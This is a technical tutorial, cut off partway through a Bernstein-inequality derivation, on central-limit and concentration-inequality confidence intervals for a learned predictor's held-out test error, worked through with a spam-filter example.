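# Confidence intervals for a learned predictor's test error: central-limit and concentration-inequality constructions

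## The quantity to be estimated and what a confidence interval promises

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that a training procedure fits to data. It takes an input, such as an email, and returns an output, such as "spam" or "not spam". To estimate how well a predictor will do on new inputs, developers usually set aside some labelled examples, run the finished predictor on them and report the average error. A different set of examples would have given a slightly different average. A confidence interval is a range around the average that allows for this sampling noise. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*).

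Most of these intervals are based on either the central limit theorem or a concentration inequality. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent values are approximately normal, which gives narrow intervals whose stated reliability is approximate. Concentration inequalities limit the probability that an average is far from its mean, which gives intervals that have a guarantee at every sample size but are usually wider.

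### Loss, test error and the held-out average

A *loss* is the penalty for one prediction. In classification the usual choice is 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Other losses, such as the squared difference between a predicted price and the actual one, can take any value in a range. The methods below assume losses between 0 and 1, and any bounded loss can be rescaled to fit.

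Write Z for the loss of one particular trained predictor on a new example, where "new" means a random draw from the population of cases that the predictor is meant for. The *test error*, or risk, is the expected value of that loss, R = E[Z]. Under 0–1 loss, R is simply the probability that the predictor gets a new example wrong. Nobody can observe R directly, since that would take the whole population. What the developers can observe is the *held-out average*, the mean loss on n examples that played no part in training:

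R̂ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ) / n

The noise in the held-out average depends on the variance of a single loss, σ² = E[(Z − R)²]. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, Z² ≤ Z, so σ² = E[Z²] − R² ≤ R − R² = R(1 − R). Under 0–1 loss, Z² = Z, so σ² equals R(1 − R) exactly. The variance is therefore at most 1/4, which a coin-flipping classifier attains, and it is much smaller for a predictor that is nearly always right.

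R is specific to one predictor. The average error of all the predictors that the same algorithm would produce from other training sets is a different target, which becomes important with cross-validation. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call this average the expected risk in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*.

Suppose a trained spam filter misclassifies 50 of n = 1,000 fresh messages, so the held-out average is 0.05. Its developers want a two-sided 95% interval for R, with a lower and an upper limit. The true error rate could be 4.5% or 5.5%, since 50 mistakes in 1,000 would be unsurprising at either rate. Every method below starts from these numbers.

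### Why holding examples out makes the problem simple

The filter stays fixed after training, so its loss on a message is a fixed function of that message. The test messages are independent draws from the same population, so the losses Z₁, …, Zₙ are independent copies of Z, each with mean R.

Whatever the predictor's inner workings, from a rule with three coefficients to a network with billions of weights, the task is to estimate the mean of one random variable between 0 and 1. Under 0–1 loss, this is the same as estimating the bias of a coin, which is how Langford (2005) presents it in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. The variance of R̂ is σ²/n, because variances of independent terms add.

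The training procedure can be anything, because an interval that contains R at least 95% of the time for each fixed predictor also does so on average over the predictors that training might have produced. The training data needn't even come from the same population as the test data, although a filter trained on mail from a different population will probably have a large R. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, similarly describes modern practice as "anything goes as far as training is concerned", so long as the testing is sound.

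Losses on the training examples don't behave this way, because the predictor is a function of those examples, so each training loss depends on all of them. Training also selects the predictor for low losses on those examples, so the average training loss tends to fall below R.

Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, points out that a model's losses on a sample are independent if the model was fixed before the data were sampled, but not if it was chosen to suit them. Fixing the model first means that the held-out examples contribute nothing to training, which matters little when data are abundant. *Small Sample Inference for Generalization Error in Classification Using the CUD Bound* (2012) addresses the case where there are too few data to spare a test set, which makes inference much harder.

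### Coverage, nominal level and width

A confidence interval is a procedure that turns n observed losses into two endpoints. Suppose the developers repeatedly drew a fresh batch of 1,000 messages, scored the same filter on each batch and computed an interval from each. R would stay the same, but the endpoints would vary. The procedure's *coverage* is the share of batches whose interval contains R. The *nominal level*, written 1 − α, is the coverage the procedure is supposed to have. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, which matches the filter's observed error rate only by coincidence.

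Coverage is a property of the procedure for constructing intervals, not of any single interval. Once the developers have used their 50 mistakes to compute the endpoints, R either lies between them or doesn't. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) state that the randomness comes from the choice of test set, with the classifier held fixed.

No one can check coverage on a real problem, because that would require knowing R. Researchers use simulations instead. For instance, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, pick a true accuracy, generate many artificial test sets from it, and count how often each kind of interval contains that accuracy.

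Coverage below the nominal level makes people overconfident. Coverage above it is safer, but often means that the interval is wider than necessary. The *width*, the distance between the endpoints, matters as well as coverage, because the interval from 0 to 1 contains every possible error rate but gives the developers no information. André and colleagues put reliability first and precision second, which seems right because comparing widths is fair only when the intervals have acceptable coverage. For most methods the width is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many test examples.

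### Two kinds of guarantee

"This is a 95% interval" can mean two different things. To state them, let 𝒫 be the set of loss distributions that the assumptions allow. For losses bounded between 0 and 1, 𝒫 contains every distribution on [0, 1]. For a distribution P in 𝒫, let R(P) be its mean and let Cₙ be the interval computed from n independent draws from P.

A method is *asymptotically exact* if, for each P in 𝒫,

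Pr(R(P) ∈ Cₙ) → 1 − α as n → ∞.

(The definition has to leave out losses that never vary, such as those of a predictor that never errs.)

A method is *finite-sample valid* if, for every n ≥ 1 and every P in 𝒫,

Pr(R(P) ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − α.

The definition of asymptotic exactness fixes the distribution P first and then lets n grow. For each P there is some sample size beyond which coverage stays within, say, half a percentage point of 95%, but that sample size can depend on P, which the developers don't know. Asymptotic exactness therefore gives no definite guarantee about coverage with 1,000 messages. Finite-sample validity guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every n, whatever the distribution, but it sets no upper limit, so a method whose coverage is always 99.9% is valid and never becomes exact. A method whose coverage stays below 95% but converges to it as n grows is asymptotically exact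 without being valid at any n.

In *Can we have it all?*, Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025) define a hierarchy of such properties. One of them, *uniform* asymptotic exactness, would close the gap between the two definitions. It requires the largest discrepancy between coverage and 1 − α over all of 𝒫 to shrink to zero, so a single sample size would bring coverage close to 1 − α for every distribution. But the paper proves that, for 0–1 outcomes with any success probability strictly between 0 and 1, no confidence set is both finite-sample valid and uniformly exact.

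Suppose the filter's true error rate is one in a million. Then 99.9% of batches of 1,000 messages contain no mistakes, and the recipe returns the same interval for all of them. Coverage is at least 99.9% if that interval includes one in a million and at most 0.1% if it doesn't, so it is never close to 95%. A larger test set doesn't help, because for any n some error rates are small enough to cause the same problem. For error rates, then, "asymptotically exact" has to mean the weaker property, with the distribution fixed in advance.

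Some methods have both that weaker property and finite-sample validity. According to Derumigny and colleagues, applied econometricians implicitly have the weaker property in mind when they rely on a normal approximation.

### What both guarantees assume

Everything so far assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the target population and that the predictor was chosen without looking at the test set. Finite-sample validity requires these conditions too. It covers every sample size and every loss distribution, but it doesn't protect against messy data in general, although people sometimes treat it as if it did.

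Langford calls independent sampling the "only unverifiable assumption" in the theory and adds that the strength of every result depends on it. In his example of a rain forecaster, independence is a reasonable approximation for well-separated days but a poor one for consecutive days. Bowyer and colleagues give a more current example, reading tests for language models in which several questions are about the same passage.

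The damage is easy to calculate. Suppose the 1,000 test messages come in groups of m from the same spam campaign, and the losses within a group have correlation ρ. The variance of the held-out average is then

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n

instead of σ²/n. With groups of ten and perfect correlation, the 1,000 messages carry as much information as 100 independent ones, and the held-out average is about three times as noisy as the usual formula implies. An inequality that holds for every n is no help to someone who has put in the wrong n.

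The draws must also come from the right population, and sometimes it isn't clear which one that is. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a language model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Like the second of these, R describes a whole population. If the test messages come from last year's mail but users receive this year's, the interval is for last year's R, and collecting more of last year's mail only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

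*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites work in which researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets by imitating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, largely because the distribution had shifted. Accuracy measured on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, so sampling noise in the original score can't explain drops of that size.

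The ban on looking at the test set is the condition people break most casually. Suppose the developers train 100 versions of the filter, each with a true error rate of 5%, and the versions make mistakes independently. They score all 100 on the same 1,000 messages and keep the one with the fewest mistakes. A typical version makes about 50, but the selected one will probably make about 34, for a test error of 3.4%. Its R is still 5%, so an interval built around 3.4% as if this version had been the only candidate is centered too low.

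If all 100 versions exist before anyone sees a test score, we can build each interval at level 1 − α/100. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is then at most α. This correction widens the intervals fairly little. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the largest estimation error over k fixed predictors as order √(log k / n). But developers often use one version's test score to decide what to build next. The next version then depends on the test set, and the union bound argument no longer applies.

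Textbooks warn against this, but how much it matters in practice is less clear. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared choosing among 30 random settings by validation score with choosing by test score. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy significantly on every benchmark, but the inflation was small compared with the variation between data splits. Variants of a real model tend to get the same hard examples wrong, so their scores differ less by luck than in the spam example. But 30 settings is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of evaluations run on popular test sets. I'd trust the result for ordinary tuning but not much beyond it.

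Dependence between the predictor and the test set is sometimes detectable. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a test that estimates R twice, once from the original test set and once from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to provoke mistakes. The adversarial examples are weighted to keep the expected value equal to R. Each estimate gets a finite-sample interval from Chernoff's or the empirical Bernstein inequality. If the predictor is independent of the test set, both intervals contain R, and therefore overlap, with high probability. If they don't overlap, the likely explanation is that the test set influenced the choice of predictor.

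## The central-limit interval and why its coverage is close to nominal

The usual interval for a test error is the held-out average plus or minus about two standard errors, where the standard error is the estimated standard deviation of that average. For the spam filter, which made 50 mistakes on 1,000 messages, this gives roughly 0.0365 to 0.0635. The interval is exact only asymptotically, but with a test set of this size its coverage is usually within about a percentage point of 95%.

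### Building the interval

The construction starts from the central limit theorem. If the losses are independent draws with mean R and a variance σ² that is finite and not zero, then

√n (R̂ − R) → N(0, σ²) in distribution as n → ∞.

When the number of held-out examples n is large, the difference between the average held-out loss and the true test error, multiplied by √n, is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual losses, as long as their variance is finite.

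If the developers knew σ, they could stop here. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so R̂ would land within 1.96σ/√n of R in about 95% of batches. But σ depends on the whole population, just as R does. The developers therefore use the sample standard deviation s, where

s² = [(Z₁ − R̂)² + … + (Zₙ − R̂)²] / (n − 1).

Slutsky's theorem justifies the swap. It says that if one sequence of random variables converges in distribution and another converges to a constant, then their product converges to the limit of the first times the constant. By the law of large numbers s converges to σ, so the ratio σ/s converges to 1, and multiplying √n(R̂ − R)/σ by that ratio leaves the normal limit unchanged. Hence

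Pr(−z ≤ √n (R̂ − R)/s ≤ z) → 1 − α,

where z is the 1 − α/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving the two inequalities for R gives R̂ ± z·s/√n.

For 0–1 loss, s² equals R̂(1 − R̂) times n/(n − 1). Ignoring that factor, the filter's variance estimate is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The standard error is √(0.0475/1,000) = 0.0069, and 1.96 standard errors is 0.0135.

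In small samples s is noisy, so Student's t correction replaces z with a quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. For a 95% interval, this quantile is 2.14 at n = 15, 1.98 at n = 100 and 1.962 at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000 the correction moves the filter's endpoints by only 0.00002. Owen (2025) notes in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* that the t interval has exactly its nominal coverage when the data are normal.

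Losses between 0 and 1 are never normal, so that exactness doesn't carry over. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls it "a bit of a red herring" but keeps the correction because it helps in practice. He calculates that without the correction, using the quantile 1.96 and a variance estimate that divides by n instead of n − 1, the interval for normal data misses 3.6% of the time on each side at n = 20 and 2.8% at n = 80, against the intended 2.5%.

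The formula uses the data only through R̂, s and n, so the interval's width depends on the spread of the losses. With 1,000 test messages, a classifier that guesses at random gets a margin of ±0.031, and the filter gets ±0.0135. If the developers instead score the filter's predicted probabilities with a graded loss, and the losses average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the margin shrinks to ±0.005. They don't need to know in advance that the losses are mostly small, because s is computed from the test losses.

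### Why the errors on the two sides cancel

The central limit theorem says nothing about how fast coverage approaches 95%. An Edgeworth expansion does. It takes the normal approximation and adds correction terms in powers of 1/√n, whose size depends on the shape of the loss distribution. Two shape measures matter most:

γ = E[(Z − R)³]/σ³ (skewness) and κ = E[(Z − R)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3 (excess kurtosis).

Skewness is positive when a distribution has a long right tail, as the losses do when a predictor is usually right but occasionally badly wrong. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. Both are zero for normal data. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that if a single loss has skewness γ and excess kurtosis κ, the average of n losses has skewness γ/√n and excess kurtosis κ/n, so skewness shrinks more slowly as n grows.

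Write T = √n(R̂ − R)/s for the quantity that the interval treats as normal. Hesterberg gives its first-order expansion,

Pr(T ≤ x) = Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x)/(6√n) + terms of order 1/n,

where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ its density. R lies above the interval when T is below −1.96, and below the interval when T exceeds 1.96. Putting in these values gives

Pr(R above the interval) ≈ 0.025 + 0.085γ/√n
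Pr(R below the interval) ≈ 0.025 − 0.085γ/√n.

The correction depends on x only through x², so it has the same value at both ends of the interval. It raises the miss probability on one side by exactly as much as it lowers the miss probability on the other, so the total differs from 5% only by terms of order 1/n.

The imbalance arises because R̂ and s rise and fall together when losses are positively skewed, so a low estimate comes with a short interval. Suppose the filter's true error rate is 0.05. Batches with 38 and 62 mistakes are equally far from the expected 50, but the first has a margin of ±0.0119, too small to reach 0.05, while the second has a margin of ±0.0149, which is large enough.

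For the two-sided error, the exact polynomial goes back to Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*. Hall treated the version with the normal quantile, and Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, worked out the one for Student's t:

coverage − (1 − α) ≈ (2zφ(z)/n) · [ (z² − 3)κ/12 − (z⁴ + 2z² − 3)γ²/18 ].

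At the 95% level, this is (0.016κ − 0.247γ²)/n. Using the normal quantile and a variance estimate with divisor n lowers coverage by a further 0.39/n, which the t interval removes. *A Sheet of Maple to Compute Second-Order Edgeworth Expansions and Related Quantities* (2018) derives the same polynomials by computer algebra. The coefficient of squared skewness is about fifteen times that of kurtosis in magnitude, so skewness usually determines how far coverage falls short.

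Two losses from the beta family, a set of distributions on [0, 1] with two shape parameters, show the range. Beta(2, 5) is mildly skewed, with γ = 0.60 and κ = −0.12. Beta(0.35, 6) piles up near zero and has a long tail, with γ = 2.53 and κ = 7.9. Its mean is 0.055, close to the filter's error rate. The expansion predicts these percentages for the 95% t interval:

| Loss | n | R above the interval | R below the interval | Coverage |
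|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly skewed | 30 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 94.7 |
| Mildly skewed | 300 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 95.0 |
| Strongly skewed | 30 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 90.1 |
| Strongly skewed | 100 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 93.5 |
| Strongly skewed | 300 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 94.5 |

With 300 examples, total coverage is within half a percentage point of 95% even for the strongly skewed loss, but R still falls above the interval more than twice as often as below it.

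The expansion doesn't apply to 0–1 loss, because it requires a loss whose values don't lie on a regular grid. Coverage under 0–1 loss also jumps up and down as n or R changes, because the number of mistakes is a whole number. For the filter, though, the binomial distribution gives the coverage directly. If R is 0.05, the interval misses when a batch contains 38 mistakes or fewer, which has probability 4.3%, or 66 or more, which has probability 1.5%. Coverage is therefore 94.2%, compared with 94.6% from the expansion. This is close to nominal, but in about three quarters of the misses the filter's true error rate is above the interval.

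### How many examples are enough

Advice on sample size varies widely. In the bootstrap paper, Owen lists the common rule of n ≥ 30 and a 1986 suggestion that 10 may be enough if the skewness is mild. He also lists a requirement of at least 4,815 observations for exponential data, which have skewness 2, and cites e-commerce data so skewed that one guideline would require 114,000. In medical imaging, André and colleagues found that reliable intervals required between a few dozen and several thousand cases.

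Much of the disagreement is about how accurate the coverage must be. Boos and Hughes-Oliver, whose 2000 guideline is behind the e-commerce figure, require only that two-sided coverage be at least 94%, which they say takes n ≥ (5.66γ)². That comes to 12 examples for the mildly skewed loss above, about 205 for the strongly skewed one and about 550 for the filter, whose 0–1 loss has skewness 4.1. Hesterberg wants the miss rate on each side to be between 2.25% and 2.75%, which requires about 1,145γ² examples by the first-order formula. For exponential data that is 4,578, close to the 4,815 in his simulations. The filter would need nearly 20,000 messages.

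Hesterberg argues for the stricter standard because people nearly always use a finding in one direction, so being too cautious on one side doesn't make up for missing too often on the other. This argument has some force for test error, since developers deciding whether to release a filter mostly care about the upper limit, which comes out too low. If they only want to report a margin of error, the two-sided standard seems adequate.

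A cheap repair exists for the one-sided problem. Hesterberg's skewness-adjusted interval is

R̂ + (s/√n) · [ k(1 + 2t²) ± t ], with k = γ̂/(6√n),

where t is the Student quantile and γ̂ the sample skewness. It keeps the width and shifts both endpoints toward the long tail. For the filter it gives 0.0378 to 0.0648. The one-sided errors then shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, at least for losses that meet the conditions of the expansion.

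### What can be proved at a given n

An Edgeworth expansion is an approximation with an unspecified remainder, so it can't certify coverage at n = 1,000. The classical result that holds at every n is the Berry–Esseen inequality. It bounds the gap between the true distribution of the standardized average and the normal one:

|Pr(√n (R̂ − R)/σ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C · E|Z − R|³ / (σ³√n) for every x.

*Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* gives C = 0.4748, and *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2022) cites a slightly smaller constant, 0.4690. With the smaller constant and R = 0.05, the bound for the filter is 0.062. It applies separately at each end of the interval, so it guarantees coverage of at least 95% − 12.3% = 82.7%, provided the developers know σ. The true coverage in that case is 95.0%.

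Derumigny and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a one-sided test about a mean with known variance. They assume that the kurtosis, which is 3 for normal data, is at most 9. Many common distributions satisfy this, including the exponential, whose kurtosis is exactly 9. Under this assumption, the bound is 2.44/√n. They call it uninformative when it exceeds the test's nominal error rate α, because it then can't rule out that the test almost never rejects. That happens for every n up to 593 at α = 0.10, up to 2,375 at α = 0.05 and up to 59,389 at α = 0.01.

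The normal approximation is much more accurate than the Berry–Esseen bound guarantees. For exponential data with n = 593 and α = 0.10, the one-term expansion estimates the error at about 0.15 percentage points, compared with a Berry–Esseen bound of 10 points. With n = 59,389 and α = 0.01, the estimate is about 0.016 points and the bound is 1 point. In both cases the bound is more than sixty times the estimated error.

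One source of the slack is that the inequality must hold for the worst distribution with a given third moment. Derumigny and colleagues recall that Esseen found a distribution in 1956 that rules out any constant below about 0.41, so sharper proofs of the same inequality could gain little. The bound also covers every x at once, and the largest gap is usually in the middle of the distribution, away from the interval's endpoints. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) shows this with data of skewness about 5, where the normal approximation at the center is off by almost 0.05 for n = 50 and by more than 0.03 for n = 100. The formula behind these figures gives an error near ±1.96 that is about two fifths as large. Bounding the error at each endpoint separately also leaves out the cancellation between the two errors.

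Derumigny and colleagues get tighter results by bounding the distance to the Edgeworth expansion instead of the normal curve. If the data are smooth enough, their bound shrinks like 1/n, but 0–1 loss isn't smooth in the required sense. They leave the case of an estimated variance to future work.

The bound also depends on quantities the developers don't know. For 0–1 loss with a small R, the ratio E|Z − R|³/σ³ is close to 1/√R, so at any fixed n the bound grows without limit as R approaches zero. A bound that covers every possible error rate is therefore useless at every n, consistent with the impossibility result for uniformly exact intervals.

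A finite-sample guarantee requires a known range for the loss. Owen recalls a 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage, which shows that for broad classes of distributions on the whole real line, any set guaranteed to contain the true mean with probability 1 − α must also contain every other number with at least that probability. The central-limit interval does not use the loss's range, so the evidence for its coverage has to come from calculations like the one for the filter and from simulation.

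### Coverage on evaluation data

A benchmark from 2026 tests the t interval on the kind of scores that evaluations of AI systems produce. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built it to choose default methods for evalstats, a Python package that analyzes small evaluations. The simulated part covers three kinds of score:

- pass/fail scores, with 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%
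- graded scores between 0 and 1, with 14 distributions, including the two beta losses above, some with 70% of the scores at exactly 0 or 1, and a mixture of two populations
- ratings from 1 to 5, with 13 distributions, some of them piled up at one end of the scale or split between both.

For each distribution and sample size, Arawjo measured every method's coverage on 2,000 artificial test sets.

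The second part uses real results from language models: 15 pairings of a model with a benchmark from a public collection, plus six models run on nine benchmarks. Here the average over a whole benchmark serves as the truth, and the simulated test sets are random subsets of it. This part has no ratings, because Arawjo struggled to find large benchmarks that use them. The t interval's coverage, in percent and averaged over the settings of each kind, was as follows:

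| n | Pass/fail, simulated | Pass/fail, real | Graded, simulated | Graded, real | Ratings, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 93.4 | 94.5 |
| 50 | 87.8 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| 100 | 91.4 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 95.0 |

On real data, the interval's coverage is within about 1.5 percentage points of 95% from n = 50 onward. Coverage is worse on the simulated pass/fail scores because Arawjo chose the pass rates partly to be difficult. Seven of the twelve are at most 10% or at least 90%, where skewness is high. Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and found a smaller shortfall, with 92.5% coverage at n = 100. Coverage for ratings is good even at n = 15, probably because a five-point scale limits how long the tail can be.

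Coverage above 95% on the real graded scores may be partly an artifact of the sampling. If Arawjo drew the subsets without replacement, 100 items would be a sizable share of a benchmark with a few hundred, and their average would tend to be closer to the benchmark's average than under independent sampling. The real-data columns would then slightly overstate every method's coverage, and more so at larger n.

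The t interval's coverage can also be far below its average. In the worst combination of distribution and sample size, it was 16.6% for pass/fail scores, 37.6% for graded scores, and 92.7% for ratings. The pass/fail figure is low mostly because of samples in which every score is the same, so s is zero and the interval is a single point.

For simulated graded scores at n = 15, the ordinary bootstrap, which takes its endpoints from the averages of many resampled test sets, covered 86.2% of the time, slightly less than the t interval. A t interval computed on the log-odds scale and transformed back worked better for graded scores. Its coverage stayed between 95.0% and 95.4% at all five sample sizes from 15 to 100, and never fell below 90.4% for any single distribution. Its average width was 0.144, against 0.138 for the plain t interval. Because this interval can reach farther toward the long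 tail than away from it, its success is consistent with skewness causing most of the shortfall in coverage.

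## Intervals from Hoeffding's, Chernoff's and Bernstein's inequalities

A concentration interval replaces the normal approximation with an inequality that holds at every sample size. Of the intervals below that the developers can compute for the spam filter, the narrowest runs from 0.0335 to 0.0710 and the widest from 0.007 to 0.093.

Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, trace Hoeffding's, Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities to the Cramér–Chernoff technique. The inequalities differ only in the step that uses information about the spread of the loss.

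### Bounding the tail

Suppose the filter's true error rate were 3%. If 50 or more mistakes in 1,000 messages would then be very unlikely, the interval should exclude 3%. In general, we need an upper bound on Pr(R̂ ≥ t) for t > R.

The basic tool is Markov's inequality, Pr(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a for any nonnegative X and a > 0. It holds because X is at least a when the event happens and at least 0 otherwise. Applying it to the held-out average gives a bound of 0.03/0.05 = 60% for the 3% filter, however many messages the developers test. Applying it to the squared deviation gives Chebyshev's inequality, whose bound σ²/(n(t − R)²) is 7.3% here. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) follows the same progression before applying Markov's inequality to the exponential function, which gives a much tighter bound.

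**Exponentiate and apply Markov's inequality.** Pick any λ > 0. Since e^x increases with x, the event R̂ ≥ t is the same as the event exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)) ≥ exp(λnt). Markov's inequality then gives

Pr(R̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) · E[exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ))].

**Use independence.** The exponential of a sum is a product, and for independent losses the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. With M(λ) = E[e^(λZ)], called the *moment generating function* of the loss, the bound becomes

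Pr(R̂ ≥ t) ≤ [e^(−λt) M(λ)]ⁿ.

If the quantity in brackets is below 1, the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows.

**Bound the moment generating function.** M(λ) depends on the whole unknown distribution of the loss. But the curve e^(λz) is convex, so between z = 0 and z = 1 it lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints: e^(λz) ≤ 1 − z + z·e^λ. Taking expectations,

M(λ) ≤ 1 − R + R·e^λ.

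The right-hand side is the moment generating function of a 0–1 loss with error rate R. So 0–1 loss is the worst case for this method among all losses with a given mean, and R is the only remaining unknown.

**Optimise λ.** The bound holds for every positive λ, so we can take the value that makes it smallest. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives e^λ = t(1 − R)/(R(1 − t)). Substituting this value gives

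Pr(R̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n · kl(t, R)), where kl(t, R) = t ln(t/R) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − R)).

The function kl is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two coins that come up heads with probabilities t and R. It is zero when t = R and grows as t and R move apart. The best λ depends on t and R but not on the test losses, so we can choose it before seeing any data. For the 3% filter, λ is 0.53 and the bound on the probability of 50 or more mistakes is 0.32%.

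### The Chernoff interval

Turning the tail bound into an interval means repeating this check for every candidate error rate p. A candidate below the observed average is out if the bound on the upper tail is less than α/2, or 2.5%, so 3% is out. For candidates above the observed average, the same derivation applied to 1 − Z gives the same expression for the lower tail. The candidates that survive are

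{ p : kl(R̂, p) ≤ ln(2/α)/n }.

The set excludes the true R only if the held-out average lands in an upper or a lower region, each of which has probability at most α/2. By the union bound, this happens with probability at most α. The set is always an interval, because kl(R̂, p) is convex in p and equals zero only at p = R̂. Its endpoints have no closed form, but a few steps of bisection find them.

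For the filter, ln(40)/1,000 = 0.00369, and the interval runs from 0.0335 to 0.0710. It reaches 0.0165 below the observed rate and 0.0210 above it.

The 2 inside the logarithm accounts for the interval having two sides, and it is easy to leave out. Seldin's textbook states one version of the inequality without it, as Pr(kl(R̂, R) ≥ ln(1/δ)/n) ≤ δ, which is true for each side separately but not for both together. For example, a single toss of a fair coin gives a relative entropy of ln 2 whether it lands heads or tails, so with δ = 1/2 the event is certain, although the inequality limits its probability to 50%. Nowak and Tánczos (2019) include the factor of 2 in *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems*.

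Some papers use ln(2√n/α) in place of ln(2/α). That version comes from a bound on the expected value of exp(n · kl(R̂, R)), which theorists need for PAC-Bayesian analysis, a way of bounding the error of predictors chosen using the same data. It is needlessly loose for one fixed predictor, and would widen the filter's interval to [0.028, 0.080].

The Chernoff interval works best when mistakes are rare. If the filter had made no mistakes, the condition would be −ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(2/α)/n, so the upper limit would be 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or 0.0037 for 1,000 messages. That limit shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) gets the same rate from a sharper version of Hoeffding's lemma, and explains that a bounded loss must have a small variance when its average is close to the edge of its range.

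For 0–1 loss, the Clopper–Pearson interval (covered in a later section) is slightly tighter than the Chernoff interval because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a bound on its tail. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the Chernoff interval as a relaxation of the Clopper–Pearson interval. The Chernoff interval, however, also covers losses that take values between 0 and 1.

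### Hoeffding's interval

Hoeffding's interval gives up some of this precision for a simple formula. The slope of kl(R̂, p) as p moves away from R̂ is (p − R̂)/(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the slope is at least 4(p − R̂) in size, and adding it up from R̂ to p gives Pinsker's inequality for coins:

kl(R̂, p) ≥ 2(R̂ − p)².

Every p in the Chernoff interval therefore satisfies 2(R̂ − p)² ≤ ln(2/α)/n, which puts it inside

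R̂ ± √(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

For the filter, the margin is √(3.689/2,000) = 0.043, so the interval runs from 0.007 to 0.093. Hoeffding's interval always contains the Chernoff interval, so if a computer is available, the only reason to prefer Hoeffding's is convenience. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that Hoeffding's 1963 paper already contained the sharper bound.

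The more familiar proof bounds the moment generating function directly, without using relative entropy. By Hoeffding's lemma, E[e^(λ(Z − R))] ≤ e^(λ²/8) for any loss Z in [0, 1] with mean R. For a deviation ε, the best choice is λ = 4ε, which gives the tail bound e^(−2nε²). A mean-zero normal variable X with variance v has E[e^(λX)] = e^(λ²v/2), so the lemma gives every loss the same bound as a normal variable with variance 1/4, the variance of a fair coin flip.

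The margin doesn't depend on the test results, so the developers can compute it before they label any messages. A margin of ±0.01 requires about 18,400 messages. But a filter that makes 50 mistakes on them gets the same margin as one that makes 500.

For a loss with range [a, b], Hoeffding's margin is b − a times as large as for a loss in [0, 1]. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the one-sided form. The Chernoff interval needs the same rescaling. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) applies this rescaling to squared error, where the upper limit of the loss is the squared difference between the largest and smallest possible labels. If that range is wide and typical errors are small, the rescaled losses are mostly close to zero, and Hoeffding's margin is large compared with the average loss.

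### Bernstein's inequality and the variance

Some losses vary much less than a coin with the same mean. Seldin's extreme case is a loss that always equals 1/2. The held-out average then always equals the expected loss. But with 1,000 examples the Chernoff interval still extends about 0.043 on each side, because the straight-line step in its derivation replaces the loss with a fair coin.

Bernstein's inequality replaces that step with one that uses the variance. Write Y = Z − R, which has mean zero and is at most 1. The exponential series is

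e^(λY) = 1 + λY + λ²Y²/2 + λ³Y³/6 + …

For positive Y, each term after the quadratic one is at most λ/3 times the term before it. The quadratic and later terms therefore add up to at most λ²Y²/(2(1 − λ/3)), provided λ < 3. For negative Y, the first three terms alone are already an upper bound. Taking expectations removes the linear term and turns Y² into σ², and since 1 + x ≤ e^x,

E[e^(λY)] ≤ exp( λ²σ² / (2(1 − λ/3)) ).

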